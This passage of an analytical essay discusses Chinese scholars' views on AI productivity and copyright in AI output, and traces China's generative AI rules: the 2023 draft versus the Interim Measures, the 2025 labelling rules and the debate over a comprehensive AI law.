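Yu expects AI to make lawyers more productive, but worries that the companies with the best algorithms will take most of the gains. Ding's article overlaps little with this subject because it concerns creative works, not professional expertise. Their views could conflict if training requires permission, because Ding would then give AI companies economic rights in the output. Companies that own the models would also own much of what the models produce, which would widen the divide in ownership that troubles Yu. Ding's alternative, a public domain open to everyone, would narrow that divide.

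Cao thinks that copyright in AI output would damage the production of knowledge by distorting the incentive to create and shrinking the material that others may freely use. Cao also expects it to make natural science less accurate, social science less diverse and art less imaginative. The argument about free material is the strongest. China Daily reports that China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, and a person can generate hundreds of images in an afternoon. If a few prompts were enough for copyright, later artists would have to work around an enormous number of private claims. The prediction about accuracy is less convincing, because copyright in a generated article doesn't affect whether its statements are true. The evidence that courts demanded in 2025 partly addresses Cao's concern, since few casual users will keep the necessary records.

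### Regulation

Yu and Ding both accept that the state should intervene. Yu calls for timely intervention without specifying the means, while Ding proposes a signature requirement only for output with high public risk. Ding's proposal is easier to turn into a rule, although someone would still have to define high risk.

The regulator changed its position considerably between the draft of April 2023 and the Interim Measures, which it issued on 13 July according to Chambers' *Navigating the Legal Requirements of Generative Artificial Intelligence in China*.

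| Subject | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China; research and internal use that do not serve the public are exempt |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
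| Prohibited output | Providers must filter it and, within three months, retrain the model or take similar steps to prevent a recurrence | Providers must stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities; no three-month limit |

No provider could have guaranteed that a language model's output was true, so the draft Measures, read literally, would have made every chatbot unlawful. The final text requires effort instead, which a court can judge by comparing a provider's precautions with those of its competitors. Providers are still responsible as content producers, and services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The Measures also forbid infringing intellectual property in training, but they do not specify whether unlicensed training is an infringement, and Ding's copyright scheme depends on that question.

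The labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, come closest to Ding's proposals. They require AI providers to attach two labels to generated content, one that people can notice and one hidden in the file's data that includes the provider's name or code. China Daily reports that platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn viewers about confirmed or suspected AI content. Users who publish AI-generated content must declare that they used AI.

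Ding would require a signature only where the public risk is high, whereas these rules cover harmless cat pictures as well as fake news reports. A practical advantage of the broader duty is that nobody has to predict which pictures will mislead people. But the duty also has a gap, because a screenshot of a generated image does not preserve the original file's hidden data.

China still had no comprehensive AI statute in mid-2026, although the State Council had placed one on its legislative agenda for 2023. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general provision on AI but did not replace the separate rules. In July two Beijing lawyers, Xu Hao and Li Ya, told China Daily that they were following research on AI governance by the national legislature and the Supreme People's Court. Both favoured explicit bans on practices such as the misuse of facial data and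 AI-assisted fraud, with room for innovation elsewhere. Xu also wanted any future law to include provisions that legislators could revise every two or three years.

Scholars disagree about how strict such a law should be. Zhang Yan and Zhang Cicheng note in *Logic and Pathways of Content Governance of Generative AI* that some scholars argue generative AI creates no new risks and needs only lenient regulation. Yu's worry about a growing digital divide suggests a need for stricter regulation, but rules on labels or illegal content would do little to change who owns the most powerful models.
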